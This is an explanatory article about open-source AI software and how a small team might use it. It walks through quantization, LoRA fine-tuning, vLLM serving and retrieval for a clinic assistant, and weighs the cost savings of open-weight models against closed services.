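# Open-source AI tools: how they help small developers and how they ease misuse

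## What are open AI tools, and how do they fit together?

Open-source AI tools are programs for training, adapting, running or connecting AI models. Their licences let anyone use, change and share them. Examples include PyTorch, which most research groups use to train models, and llama.cpp, which can run a language model on a laptop. Students, start-ups and large companies build on this software, usually without paying for it. People who want an AI system that no company supervises build on it too.

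The tools are separate from the models they run. Meta attaches conditions to its Llama models, for example, but the programs that load a Llama file carry no such conditions and can load many other models too. Most of the public argument about "open AI" is about the models, but few people could use a downloaded model without the software.

### What a trained model is

A language model or an image generator is stored as a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights. To set them during training, a program runs examples through the model, measures how far each output is from the right one, and shifts every number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough rounds, the developer saves the result. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) describes the saved weights as the values that determine how a model turns a user's prompt into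 a response.

To get an answer out of the file, a computer also needs a description of the model's architecture (which numbers to multiply together, and in what order) and a program to do the arithmetic. It also needs a tokenizer, which cuts text into numbered pieces. For a language model, the program works out the most likely next pieces of text, picks one, adds it to the end and repeats, doing billions of multiplications at every step. The result is only raw text. A chatbot is the easiest product to make from a language model, but Nobel and colleagues point out that it still takes engineers to build a system around the weights.

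Closed models need all this software too, but the company that owns the model runs the software, and the customer sees a text box. Someone who downloads a model's weights has to find the software elsewhere, and open-source projects now supply nearly every piece.

### The layers of software

Numerical libraries such as PyTorch and Google's TensorFlow form the bottom layer. They do arithmetic on large blocks of numbers and pass the heavy work to graphics processors (GPUs). They also automatically calculate how much each parameter contributed to an error, a step that training depends on. A researcher can therefore describe a network in a few dozen lines of code without working out the calculus by hand.

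PyTorch contains nothing specific to any one model. The code for particular models is in model libraries, the next layer up. Transformers, from the company Hugging Face, has working code for hundreds of architectures and a common set of commands for using them, so a programmer can often swap one language model for another by changing a name. Diffusers does the same for image and video generators. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million published models and found that Transformers was the library listed most often in the models' descriptions.

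Fine-tuning libraries, such as PEFT and Unsloth, let developers train an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. They often do this by adding an adapter, a small file of extra parameters, without changing the original weights.

A model's file format determines which programs can open it. Safetensors, the usual format for newly published weights, stores numbers and a short description of them. An older format that PyTorch users relied on could also contain code that ran when somebody opened the file. GGUF, the format of the llama.cpp project, packs the weights, the tokenizer and the settings into one file. Its weights are usually quantized, which means they use fewer bits per parameter, so that the model fits on cheaper hardware.

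A runtime loads such a file and produces outputs from it. *llama.cpp v1.0.0* (Bevenius, 2026) describes the llama.cpp runtime as running on everything from consumer machines to high-end company servers. Ollama, which began as a wrapper around llama.cpp, adds a catalogue of models and a simple installer. vLLM serves many users at once from data-centre GPUs.

A runtime by itself only returns the model's output. Agent frameworks such as LangChain let the model use other software. The framework gives the model a list of available programs, such as a web browser and a code interpreter, and checks the model's output for a request to use one. It then runs that program and returns the result to the model. This repeats until the model finishes the task or reaches a limit set by the developer.

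The last layer is the model hub, a website where people publish and find these files. Hugging Face runs the largest. Each model there has a page with its files, its licence and usually a description called a model card. The libraries and runtimes can fetch a model from the hub by name, so a script of a few lines can download several gigabytes of weights and start using them.

### One model, from upload to first answer

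In late October 2026, flint, a text model with 40 billion parameters, topped the trending list on Hugging Face's *Models* page. Its developer, RecursiveSI, had uploaded the weights. At 16 bits per parameter, a common precision for published weights, a model of that size takes up about 80 gigabytes, far more than a gaming graphics card can hold.

Unsloth then published a GGUF copy. Unsloth is the name of both a fine-tuning library and an account on the hub. Hugging Face's summer report, as quoted by Constellation Research, describes the latter as a community account for quantized and fine-tuning-ready builds. At 4 bits per parameter, 40 billion parameters need about 20 gigabytes, which fits on one high-end gaming card or a well-equipped laptop.

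Ollama can fetch GGUF files directly from Hugging Face. If the runtime supports the model's architecture, one command downloads the file, loads it into memory and opens a chat prompt. Ollama also starts a small server on the same machine that accepts requests in the format OpenAI uses for its own service, so an application written for OpenAI's models can often switch to the local one by changing the address it sends requests to. The developer needs no account with RecursiveSI, and RecursiveSI cannot see what the developer asks.

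Download counts suggest how much the middle step matters, since many downloads are of copies that the original laboratory did not make. Hugging Face showed about 14,000 downloads for RecursiveSI's own files and 178,000 for Unsloth's copy. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a much larger model, the original had 117,000 downloads and a compressed version from the research group ISTA-DASLab had 1.38 million. The pattern does not always hold. Alibaba's own upload of Qwen3.8-27B had 7.5 million downloads, far more than any derivative on the same page. These figures count requests for files, so one person can be counted several times.

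Repackaging is also a large part of what people do with a new model. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 derivatives when Laufer and colleagues took their snapshot. Of the 18 made directly from IBM's files, five were fine-tuned versions and 13 were quantized copies.

### How the tools developed

University groups wrote the first widely used libraries for neural networks, among them Theano in Montréal and Caffe at Berkeley. *From OSS to Open Source AI* (Ye and Zhou, 2026) cites an early appeal by Sören Sonnenburg and colleagues, who called the field's shortage of open software a serious obstacle to research. Google released TensorFlow in 2015, and Facebook followed with PyTorch in early 2017. In late 2018 Hugging Face, until then the maker of a chatbot app, published code that let PyTorch users load Google's language model BERT, and that code grew into the Transformers library.

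Earlier open AI tools were made for programmers. Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI released in August 2022, could run on a gaming PC, and within weeks volunteers had built point-and-click interfaces for it. Language models also became easier to run on personal computers in early 2023. Meta had offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and someone leaked them. In March, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, which ran LLaMA on a MacBook.

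LangChain appeared in October 2022, and Auto-GPT, a program that let a model pursue a goal through many steps, followed in March 2023. In November 2024, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to other software. Citing Hugging Face's autumn report, the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网 (2026) says in *Hugging Face报告* that software for agents and their tools made up about 20 per cent of the new demonstration apps that Hugging Face could classify between January and September 2026, up from 3 per cent in 2024.

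### The size of the main hub

More than 18 million people were using Hugging Face by 3 September 2026, and they had shared more than 3 million models. These figures come from *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, in which Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), announced that the chip maker had agreed to buy the company. Hugging Face (2026) had reported 13 million users and just over 2 million models for 2025. The site's counter showed 3,192,960 models in late October.

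Huang put the number of datasets at 500,000, the same figure Hugging Face gave for 2025. That figure is probably out of date, since theCUBE Research reports a rise from 711,000 in January 2026 to one million in August.

These totals don't measure how many useful models exist. The 3 million include quantized copies and abandoned experiments, and roughly 200 models account for about half of all downloads. According to 凤凰网, software that identified itself as an AI agent also created about one in seven new repositories (project folders that hold a model, dataset or app) in September 2026.

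### What "open" means for software and for models

The word "open" has a settled meaning for software. An open-source program comes with its source code and a licence that lets anyone run, change and redistribute it for any purpose. PyTorch, Transformers, llama.cpp, vLLM and LangChain all meet that definition.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. Its developer may withhold everything else, and the licence may limit how the model is used and by whom. Nobel and colleagues found that the licence for Llama 3.2 forbids certain uses and requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get a separate licence from Meta. Meta had also not published the model's training data.

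The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the accepted definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. It requires that users be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it, as they can with open-source software. So that users can exercise these freedoms, the developer must release the parameters, the complete code used to train and run the system, and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

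The developer does not have to release all the data. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* defends this choice with the example of medical AI, where the law may allow a hospital to train on patient records but forbid it to share them. Critics wanted full access to every dataset, but the Initiative replied that requiring this would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche.

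When volunteers tested existing models against the definition, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed. Most of the best-known releases since then also fall short. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found none with the data recipe that the definition requires. Fully open models are a small minority. Mozilla mentions one from a Swiss public consortium, which released a national model together with its data and training code.

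Without the missing parts, outsiders can fine-tune an open-weight model, compress it or build a product on it, but they cannot retrain it from the beginning with a different design. Nobel and colleagues argue that even a brilliant engineer outside Meta could not have turned Llama 2 into Llama 3, whereas Apple could build its own operating system on code from Berkeley because the source was open. Outsiders also rarely contribute improvements to the original model. Ye and Zhou compared about 1.4 million software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with a similar number of model repositories on Hugging Face. They found that nearly 99 per cent of the contributors to the models belonged to the organisation that had published them or to Hugging Face's staff.

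Outside contributors improve the tools by sending in fixes, as they always have with open-source software, while most of the models remain the work of whoever trained them. The open-source definition does not address safety for tools or models. The Open Source Initiative treats responsible use as a separate issue, and a licence that banned harmful uses would not meet the definition, which requires that people be allowed to use the system for any purpose.

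### Published is not the same as usable

A model can be free to download but too expensive for nearly everyone to run. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open-weight model at the time. Loading it even at reduced precision took at least eight Nvidia H100 processors, which at about $25,000 each cost $200,000, not including the servers to house them. Smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning they were trained to imitate it, could run on a personal computer.

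Solaiman and colleagues distinguish release from access, which they divide into three kinds: resourcing, technical usability and utility. Resourcing means hardware. Technical usability depends on software and skill, including whether there is an interface and whether fine-tuning takes a week of programming or a few clicks. Utility includes whether the model works in the user's language and whether it is properly documented. A laboratory completes the release when it uploads the weights, but access keeps changing afterwards, and much of the change comes from people unconnected to the laboratory.

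Professional developers run into the same gap. In a survey for Mozilla, open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, which Mozilla attributes to tooling rather than capability. The answers only partly support this explanation. Quality does not seem to be the main obstacle, since only 17 per cent of respondents complained that open models performed too poorly. But the most common complaint, at 27 per cent, was the cost of infrastructure and computing, which better software can reduce but not eliminate. Maintenance (24 per cent) and complex deployment (23 per cent) fit Mozilla's explanation better.

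The effort needed to use an AI model holds back both small companies and people with worse intentions. Solaiman and colleagues write that free libraries and frameworks, such as PyTorch and Ollama, help start-ups and poorly funded researchers catch up, but that malicious users have equal access to them. They also note that interfaces let people use a model without programming, whether they are doctors, teachers or attackers. When RecursiveSI uploaded flint, mostly people with data-centre hardware or an expensive workstation could run it at full size. Anyone with a good gaming PC could run Unsloth's copy.

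## How does a small team build and run a product with them?

Suppose two developers want to build an assistant for a medical clinic. A nurse or receptionist types a question, such as how long a patient has to fast before a particular blood test. The assistant answers from the clinic's protocols, referral rules and letters, and links to the document it used. The clinic has about 5,000 pages of these documents. Some concern patients, so the clinic would rather not send them to an outside company. The developers own a desktop computer with a 24 GB graphics card, and they can't afford to train a model from scratch.

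Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues write in *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) that free software now covers nearly every stage of such a project, from loading the data to monitoring the finished system, and that a team can ship a working prototype in days rather than months. They give no measurement for the second claim, and they work at Red Hat, which sells support for open-source software, but the claim is plausible for a prototype. A product that a clinic can rely on takes longer, mostly because of work that libraries don't cover.

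### Choosing the model

The developers pick Granite-4.2-8B, which IBM released on 25 August 2026. The model can process up to about 131,000 tokens at a time, according to IBM's *Granite-4.2-8B* (2026). A token is a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word. IBM tested the model in twelve languages and trained it to write out its reasoning before answering. The developers can shorten this reasoning or switch it off.

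A small team that downloads a model skips training one from scratch, which is the most expensive part of the work. LLM Reference's *Granite 4.1 Models by IBM Research* (2026) puts the training data of the previous Granite generation at about 15 trillion tokens. IBM then trained that generation's 8-billion-parameter base model further on a cluster of Nvidia GB200 processors.

Developers pay nothing for IBM's Granite 4.2. IBM Research's *Granite 4.2 brings native reasoning to enterprise agents* presents the model as suitable for running on a customer's own premises, and its Apache 2.0 licence lets developers alter it and sell what they build. They would have to check the licence before moving to another model, even one from the same family. Alibaba published Qwen3.8-27B under Apache 2.0, but the much larger Max model has more restrictive terms. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache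 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* reports that Max users who cross a $50 million threshold must negotiate with Alibaba or move to its paid service.

### Fitting it into memory

Eight billion parameters take up 16 GB at 16 bits (two bytes) each, or 4 GB at 4 bits each. Real files are somewhat larger, partly because "8B" is rounded. Ollama lists the previous Granite 8B at 8.79 billion parameters, and the new one is the same size, so each takes up 17.6 GB at 16 bits per parameter.

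This would fit on the developers' card, leaving only about 6 GB for everything else the runtime has to hold. They can free more memory by using a quantized version.

Quantization is a form of rounding. Suppose a model's weights include 0.12, −0.70, 0.33 and 0.04. Four bits can represent sixteen values, which is enough to store each weight as a whole number between −7 and 7. The program divides the largest weight, ignoring its sign, by 7 to get a scale, here 0.10. It then divides every weight by the scale and rounds the results to 1, −7, 3 and 0. The file stores those four whole numbers and the scale. To use the weights, the runtime multiplies the stored numbers by the scale and gets 0.10, −0.70, 0.30 and 0.00. The rounding changes each weight by at most half the scale.

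If the second weight were unusually large, say −7.0, the scale would be 1.0 and the other three weights would all round to zero. Programs therefore cut each matrix into small blocks, each with its own scale, so that an outlier affects only the weights in its own block. The 8-bit version in mrutkows's *granite-4.2-8b-q4-mlx*, a collection of copies for Apple computers, uses blocks of 64 weights. llama.cpp's usual 8-bit format uses blocks of 32, each with a 16-bit scale, which adds half a bit per weight.

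The developers don't have to do the rounding themselves. The hub user bartowski, in *granite-4.2-8b-GGUF*, offers the model in 24 versions, including these:

| Version | File size | Bits per parameter | bartowski's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 17.59 GB | 16 | full weights |
| Q8_0 | 9.35 GB | 8.5 | extremely high quality |
| Q6_K | 7.52 GB | 6.8 | very high, near perfect |
| Q4_K_M | 5.54 GB | 5.0 | good, the default choice |
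| Q3_K_M | 4.49 GB | 4.1 | low |
| Q2_K | 3.58 GB | 3.3 | very low but usable |

The "4-bit" version uses about 5 bits per parameter because it includes the scales and keeps some of the more sensitive matrices at higher precision. To decide where precision matters most, bartowski ran the model on 573 chunks of sample text, more than half of them conversations in which a model calls other software. The rounding is then more accurate for the weights that had the most effect when the model processed those samples.

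The ratings are one experienced volunteer's judgement, without test scores for this model. *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (Kurtic, Marques and colleagues, 2024) offers better evidence, from more than 500,000 evaluations of quantized versions of Llama 3.1. An 8-bit floating-point format lost essentially no accuracy. Well-tuned 8-bit integers lost between 1 and 3 per cent, and 4-bit weights did about as well. Using fewer bits usually loses more accuracy, though the number of bits a usable model needs is falling. Hugging Face's *Four weeks of open weights* (2026) describes Prism ML's Bonsai-27B, which uses 1.125 bits per weight, takes up 3.9 GB and keeps about 90 per cent of its 16-bit benchmark scores. For the clinic, average accuracy matters less than whether the errors fall on dosages and dates, which only a test on the clinic's own questions can show.

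Smaller weights also make the model faster, because the card has to read nearly every weight from memory each time it produces a token. A high-end gaming card reads about 1,000 GB a second, which limits the 16-bit model to about 57 tokens a second for a single user. The 5.54 GB version could in theory reach 180.

Once llama.cpp has loaded that version, the developers have a private chatbot, but it has no information from the clinic's documents. The work up to this point takes them an evening.

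### Changing how the model answers

The team may want the assistant to answer in the clinic's style, with the instruction first, the exceptions after it and the document's name at the end. Describing this style in the prompt is often enough. If it isn't, they can fine-tune the model on a few hundred good answers.

Ordinary fine-tuning changes every weight and needs far more memory than running the model. The training program must store each weight, the direction to shift it, and several running averages that the usual training method uses. In a common set-up this takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 141 GB for Granite, not counting memory for the training examples.

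Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) found a cheaper way in *LoRA*. They leave the original weights alone and train a small correction beside them. A square matrix in Granite with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16.8 million parameters, and a full correction would have as many. LoRA instead builds the correction by multiplying two thin matrices, one with 4,096 rows and 16 columns, the other with 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product has the full 4,096 by 4,096 shape, but the number of parameters to train is only

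16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072,

or 0.8 per cent of the original. The number 16 is the adapter's rank. One of the thin matrices starts out filled with zeros, so the correction is zero at first and training begins from the model's existing behaviour.

A rank-16 correction can change the matrix's output in only 16 independent directions, but Hu and colleagues argued that adapting a model to a task rarely needs more. In their tests on the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning with up to 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters and a third of the memory. Biderman and colleagues (2024) later found in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* that, on large sets of programming and mathematics examples, LoRA usually learned less than full fine-tuning but also did less damage to the model's existing abilities. It can easily learn a house style from a few hundred answers. Developers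 also use it for harder tasks. In *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week*, Raschka (2026) describes BTL-3, a rank-32 adapter that specialises a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model for coding agents, and takes its strong results as a sign that the method is still useful.

If the developers put a rank-16 adapter on every large matrix in Granite's 40 layers, they train about 49 million parameters, 0.6 per cent of the total. The finished adapter is a file of about 100 MB. They could keep a separate adapter for each clinic and load each one on top of the same base model.

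Training still requires holding the 17.6 GB base model in memory. *QLoRA*, by Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023), reduces this by quantizing the frozen weights to 4 bits while training the adapter at higher precision. During each step, the program converts the weights it needs back to 16 bits, does the calculation and discards the converted copy. The sixteen values a 4-bit weight can take lie closer together near zero, where most weights are, which reduces the rounding error. QLoRA also quantizes the scales, which saves another 0.37 bits per parameter, and moves some of the data it needs for training to the computer's ordinary memory when the graphics card is about to run out of memory.

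Dettmers and colleagues used it to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model on one 48 GB card, which would otherwise have needed more than 780 GB. For Granite, the frozen weights shrink to about 6 GB, so even a 12 GB card might be enough if the examples are short. Libraries such as PEFT and Unsloth supply the code. A training run on a few hundred examples takes an hour or so, but writing 500 examples at five minutes each takes a member of the clinic's staff a full working week.

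The developers shouldn't use fine-tuning to teach the model the clinic's documents. A fine-tuned model may recall a protocol inaccurately and can't cite the page it came from. When the clinic changes a rule, somebody would have to retrain the model. The model could also reveal patient details from its training examples to someone with no right to see them.

### Serving the whole clinic from one card

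A chat page on one desktop is enough for a demonstration. For thirty staff, the developers switch to vLLM, which replaces the serving system that a closed-model provider would run for them.

The number of people it can serve depends mainly on a second use of memory, the key-value cache. To choose the next token, a language model compares the current position with every earlier one. In each layer it does this using two lists of numbers for each earlier token, called a key and a value. Computing them again for every new token would be very slow, so the runtime keeps them. For each token, the cache needs

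2 × layers × key-value heads × head width × bytes per number.

The 2 stands for the key and the value. A head is one of several comparisons that a layer makes in parallel, and its width is how many numbers each comparison uses. Granite has 40 layers and 8 key-value heads of width 128, and it stores each number in 2 bytes, so each token takes 163,840 bytes, or 160 KiB. A conversation of 8,192 tokens takes 1.25 GiB. A model with 32 layers and the same heads, such as Llama 3.1 8B, needs 128 KiB a token and 1 GiB for the same conversation. At Granite's full length of 131,072 tokens, one conversation would fill 20 GiB, nearly the whole card. It would need four times as much memory if Granite's 32 attention heads didn't share keys and values in groups of four.

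Early serving programs wasted much of this memory. The length of an answer isn't known in advance, so the programs set aside one unbroken stretch of memory for the longest answer allowed. Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023), who created vLLM, found in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* that only 20 to 38 per cent of the cache memory held real tokens in the systems they examined.

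Their solution, PagedAttention, is based on how an operating system manages memory. vLLM divides the cache into small blocks, typically of 16 tokens, and assigns them one at a time as a conversation grows. The blocks can be anywhere on the card, and a table records each conversation's blocks and their order. At most one block per conversation is partly empty, which for Granite wastes less than 2.5 MiB. Conversations that start with the same text can also share blocks, so the card needs to hold only one copy of the assistant's standing instructions.

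For vLLM, the developers can use an 8-bit version that IBM made and published in *Granite Quantized Models*, which needs 9 or 10 GB. If 12 GiB of the card is then free for the cache, a server that reserved 8,192 tokens for each conversation could hold nine. A typical question with its documents and answer takes about 3,500 tokens, or 0.53 GiB, so with paging the card can hold 22. The developers also have to lower the length limit in IBM's example command, because the full 131,072 tokens it sets would need more memory than the card has left.

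Keeping more conversations in memory also lets the card produce more tokens each time it reads the weights. With 22 people's conversations in memory, one read can produce a token for each person. vLLM regroups the requests after every token, so when a short answer finishes, a new question can take its place without waiting for the longer answers. In tests by Kwon and colleagues, vLLM handled two to four times as many requests as the best earlier systems with the same delay. Other serving programs have since adopted paging, so developers can no longer use this comparison to choose between them.

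Twenty-two simultaneous questions are plenty for a staff of thirty, who spend most of the day doing something else.

### Letting the model consult the documents

The clinic's 5,000 pages contain around 2.5 million tokens, about twenty times what Granite can process at once. Even if they fitted, a short prompt with the right page in it would take less computation and be more likely to produce the right answer. IBM tested Granite on RULER, a set of tasks that involve finding and combining information in long texts, and its score fell from 81 with 64,000 tokens of text to 71 with 128,000.

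The usual solution is retrieval-augmented generation. Lewis, Perez and colleagues introduced the name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), where they combined a text generator with a searchable index of Wikipedia and trained the two together. Most small teams skip the joint training and paste the search results into the prompt.

First, the developers use a converter such as Docling, an open-source program that began at IBM, to turn the clinic's PDFs and scanned letters into plain text. They cut the text into passages of about 400 tokens with a little overlap, which gives roughly 7,000 passages. A small embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. With 768 numbers per passage, the whole index takes about 20 MB, which fits easily in an ordinary computer's memory.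 The graphics card can build it in minutes.

When a nurse asks how long a patient should go without food before a cholesterol test, the same embedding model turns the question into a vector. The program compares it with all 7,000 vectors and picks the closest. It can find a page headed "Fasting lipid panel" even though the question contains none of those words. This search is weaker on exact names and codes, so developers often run a keyword search as well and merge the results. The program then puts the best five or six passages into the prompt with the question and an instruction to answer only from those passages and to say when they don't contain the answer.

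LangChain and LlamaIndex provide all these steps, and a first version takes perhaps a hundred lines of code. The clinic can correct the assistant by replacing a document, and staff can check an answer against its source.

But the search introduces its own mistakes. It may return the 2023 protocol instead of the 2026 one because the two mean almost the same thing, or return a passage that begins just after the sentence limiting it to adults. The model then writes a fluent but wrong answer that links to a real document. Attaching dates and section headings to each passage prevents some of these errors. Before the search, the developers also need to exclude documents the user has no right to see, since a model can repeat anything in its prompt.

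### Adding an agent framework

Staff soon want the assistant to do more than answer questions, such as look up which doctor is on duty or draft a referral letter. An agent framework can connect the model to functions that the developers write for these jobs. In IBM's example, the model calls a weather function by writing its name and "Boston" in a fixed format. It gets back 72°F and partly cloudy, and turns that into a sentence.

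The model only writes text, and the framework controls whether that text triggers an action, so the developers can set firm limits in ordinary code. The clinic's assistant might be able to read the duty rota and save a draft letter but have no function for sending one, and the code might stop it after five steps.

Document search can also be one of these functions, so that the model can search, read the result and search again with better terms. IBM's *Granite 4.2* promotes the model for this kind of work and notes that a vLLM server connects directly to several existing coding agents. The framework replaces a lot of tedious code for parsing requests, retrying failures and keeping track of the conversation.

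An 8-billion-parameter model isn't very dependable as an agent. In IBM's own tests, Granite scored 52 out of 100 on BFCL, a benchmark of function calling, and 58 on τ³-bench, which tests agents on longer tasks. The benchmark tasks are harder than looking up a rota, but the scores suggest that the developers should fix the sequence of steps in code wherever they can and leave the model few choices. Agents also use more tokens, because the conversation grows with every step and the model has to process all of it each time.

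### What it costs each month

The software is free, so the monthly costs are hardware, electricity and time. This comparison with a commercial service assumes that each question uses 3,000 tokens of input, mostly retrieved passages, and 500 tokens of output, including brief reasoning. If 30 staff each ask ten questions a day, they ask 6,600 questions in a month of 22 working days.

The estimate for the commercial service uses Alibaba's price for its Max model, which eWeek gives as $2 per million input tokens. Alibaba licenses the model's weights on restrictive terms, but cloud customers use it just as they would a closed model. If output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, a common ratio, each question costs 0.6 cents for input and 0.5 cents for output, or 1.1 cents in all. The clinic's monthly bill is then about $73.

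The developers can either buy or rent the hardware to host Granite. A $3,000 workstation used for three years costs $83 a month, plus about $22 for electricity. Renting a 24 GB card at $0.50 an hour and leaving it on costs $365 a month. These hardware prices are assumptions, and rents vary a good deal between providers. Self-hosting breaks even when the number of questions per month equals the monthly cost divided by 1.1 cents.

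| Set-up | Cost per month | Questions needed to match the $2 service |
|---|---|---|
| Own workstation | $105 | 9,600 |
| Rented card | $365 | 33,000 |
| Rented card and four hours' maintenance at $75 an hour | $665 | 60,000 |

One clinic with 6,600 questions falls short of all these figures. If the developers sell the assistant to several clinics and serve them all from one rented card, they cover the rent with five clinics and the maintenance with ten. One card could handle that load, because 60,000 questions spread over office hours require fewer than 50 output tokens a second on average, though the busiest minutes would need more.

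The result depends a lot on the price of the alternative. At $5 per million input tokens, with the same ratio of output price to input price, the rented card would break even at about 13,000 questions. The two options would then cost the same, but a large commercial model would write better answers than Granite.

A much cheaper alternative is a small open-weight model hosted by another company. LLM Reference lists Granite 4.1 8B at $0.05 per million input tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, compared with Alibaba's price of 40 times as much for Max. With the same assumption about output, the clinic would pay less than $2 a month. The developers would need 1.3 million questions a month to justify renting a card, more than one card could easily answer in office hours. Anyone who only wants the cheapest answers from a small model is better off letting someone else host it.

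The clinic's reason for self-hosting is to keep its documents on a machine it controls. On these figures, and excluding maintenance, self-hosting costs about $30 a month more than the large commercial model if the developers use a workstation, and nearly $300 more if they rent a card. Renting also weakens that reason, because the documents then pass through a cloud company's computer.

Switching from a hosted model to a local one is easy, since a local server can accept the same requests. The developers could start with a hosted model and invented documents, then move to their own graphics card when the clinic signs a contract.

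### What the developers still have to supply

No library contains the right answers to the clinic's questions, so somebody who knows the clinic has to write perhaps 200 realistic questions, each with the correct answer and the page that supports it. The developers can then measure how often the search finds the right page and, separately, how often the model answers correctly when it has that page. They should repeat the test whenever they change the prompt, the quantization or the model. Even 200 questions give only a rough measure. If the assistant gets 90 per cent right, the margin of error is about four percentage points either way, so the test could easily miss a small loss from quantization.

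Sidhpurwala and colleagues argue that developers need this kind of evidence about the whole system because they can't tell from a description of the model alone how it will behave in a particular product. They want system makers to publish how they tested the system, where its data came from and which weaknesses they know about. Where accuracy is low on an important topic, a person should check the output before anyone acts on it. They also report that over half the repositories on Hugging Face have incomplete documentation. Granite is better documented than most, but the developers couldn't learn from anything IBM publishes how often the model misreads this clinic's referral rules.

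The team also has to protect the system by controlling who can log in, encrypting the documents, keeping logs that don't leak patient details, and configuring the server safely, since the default settings may not be secure. IBM signs its model files cryptographically so that users can verify where they came from. The signature doesn't cover a copy that a volunteer has quantized, so anyone who downloads one has to trust the volunteer. IBM also warns that the model may occasionally give inaccurate, biased or unsafe answers and recommends running a separate safety filter alongside it.

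Developers have no support line to call when something breaks unless they pay for one. Granite 4.2 needs vLLM 0.20 or later, and IBM recommends an extra file from the model's repository so that the server separates the reasoning from the answer properly. An update to any of these parts can stop the others from working. The four hours of monthly maintenance in the table are an optimistic guess for a quiet month.

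Finally, the clinic needs a lawyer, because the Apache 2.0 license covers the use of the model but not of medical records. In the United States, the health privacy law HIPAA generally requires a clinic to sign a special contract with any company that handles patient information on its behalf. That would usually include the two developers and any firm that rents them a server. If the assistant goes beyond quoting the clinic's protocols and recommends treatment for a particular patient, regulators may treat it as a medical device, which requires far more evidence than a test of 200 questions.

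## How much do small developers gain?

The developers in the previous section avoided the cost of training a model, but with one clinic as a customer, a commercial service would have cost them less than their own hardware. It is hard to say how typical they are because there seems to be no large study comparing small companies that use open tools with similar companies that don't. The available evidence consists of prices and usage on a few marketplaces, Hugging Face download counts, surveys, and forum posts. Most of it measures open-weight models and covers the tools only indirectly.

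In the best-known survey on the subject, 89 per cent of organisations using AI had open-source AI somewhere in their systems. The figure comes from a 2025 report by the Linux Foundation, the non-profit that hosts PyTorch. Meta commissioned the report while promoting Llama. The figure is believable, but it is a poor measure of benefit because it includes both companies that run their main product on open software and companies where one programmer has installed a library.

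### What open models cost to use

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) studied the prices of open and closed models on the OpenRouter marketplace, using daily prices and token counts from May to September 2025. That summer the average closed model, weighted by use, cost $1.86 per million input tokens. The average open model cost $0.23, or 87 per cent less. Nagle also works for the Linux Foundation.

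Competition explains much of the difference. Only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft sold access to GPT-5, while 16 companies offered DeepSeek-V3 and could undercut one another. Extra sellers don't lower the price of a closed model in the same way. For example, five services offered Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all at the same price.

The saving depends on how many tokens a developer uses. The clinic's assistant processes about 20 million input tokens a month, so at these average prices an open model would save its developers about $32 a month. A start-up whose product processes 10 billion input tokens a month would save $16,300, enough to pay a programmer.

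Open models were also nearly as good on standard tests. On GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, they averaged about 90 per cent of the closed models' scores. In the first half of 2024, an open model took 27 weeks on average to match the best closed one on this test, and a year later the average was 13 weeks. Yet open models handled only about 20 per cent of the tokens on OpenRouter and earned 4 per cent of the revenue.

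### The $24.8 billion estimate

Nagle and Yue then estimated how much money customers could have saved by switching. For each week from June to August 2025, they looked for closed models that had a cheaper open rival with a higher benchmark score. GPT-4.1 was one. It cost $2.00 per million tokens and scored 67 per cent on GPQA, while an open Qwen model with 235 billion parameters cost $0.18 and scored 75 per cent. Wherever they found such a pair, they moved all the closed model's usage to the open one and calculated

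saving = tokens used × (closed price − open price).

For a billion tokens of GPT-4.1, that comes to $1,820. A closed model often had several better and cheaper rivals, so they repeated the exercise with three rules for choosing one. Picking the best performer cut total spending on OpenRouter by 57 per cent, picking the best value by 71 per cent, and picking the cheapest by 80 per cent.

OpenRouter handles less than 1 per cent of the market, so Nagle and Yue's last step was to scale up to the whole market. The investment firm Menlo Ventures had estimated it at $8.6 billion for the first half of 2025. Nagle and Yue assumed exponential growth and got $35.1 billion for the full year, which puts about three-quarters of the spending in the second half. Multiplying that total by 70.6 per cent gives $24.8 billion. With other market estimates and the other two rules, the result ranges from $20.1 billion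 to $48.3 billion.

The calculation uses benchmark scores to measure how useful a model is to each customer. A company that has spent months adjusting its prompts to GPT-4.1 may get worse results from Qwen at first, whatever the two models score on science questions, and it would have to pay someone to test this. The calculation also assumes that both models need the same number of tokens for a job, though some models write far more reasoning than others. It also holds prices fixed, though closed providers would probably have cut theirs if customers had moved to open models en masse.

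Nagle and Yue acknowledge that customers may have had good reasons to stay, such as trust in a brand or reluctance to use a foreign model. They describe the $24.8 billion as the value customers implicitly placed on everything other than price and test scores. They also argue that people who sign up for OpenRouter are unusually willing to try alternatives, so customers elsewhere may have passed up even more.

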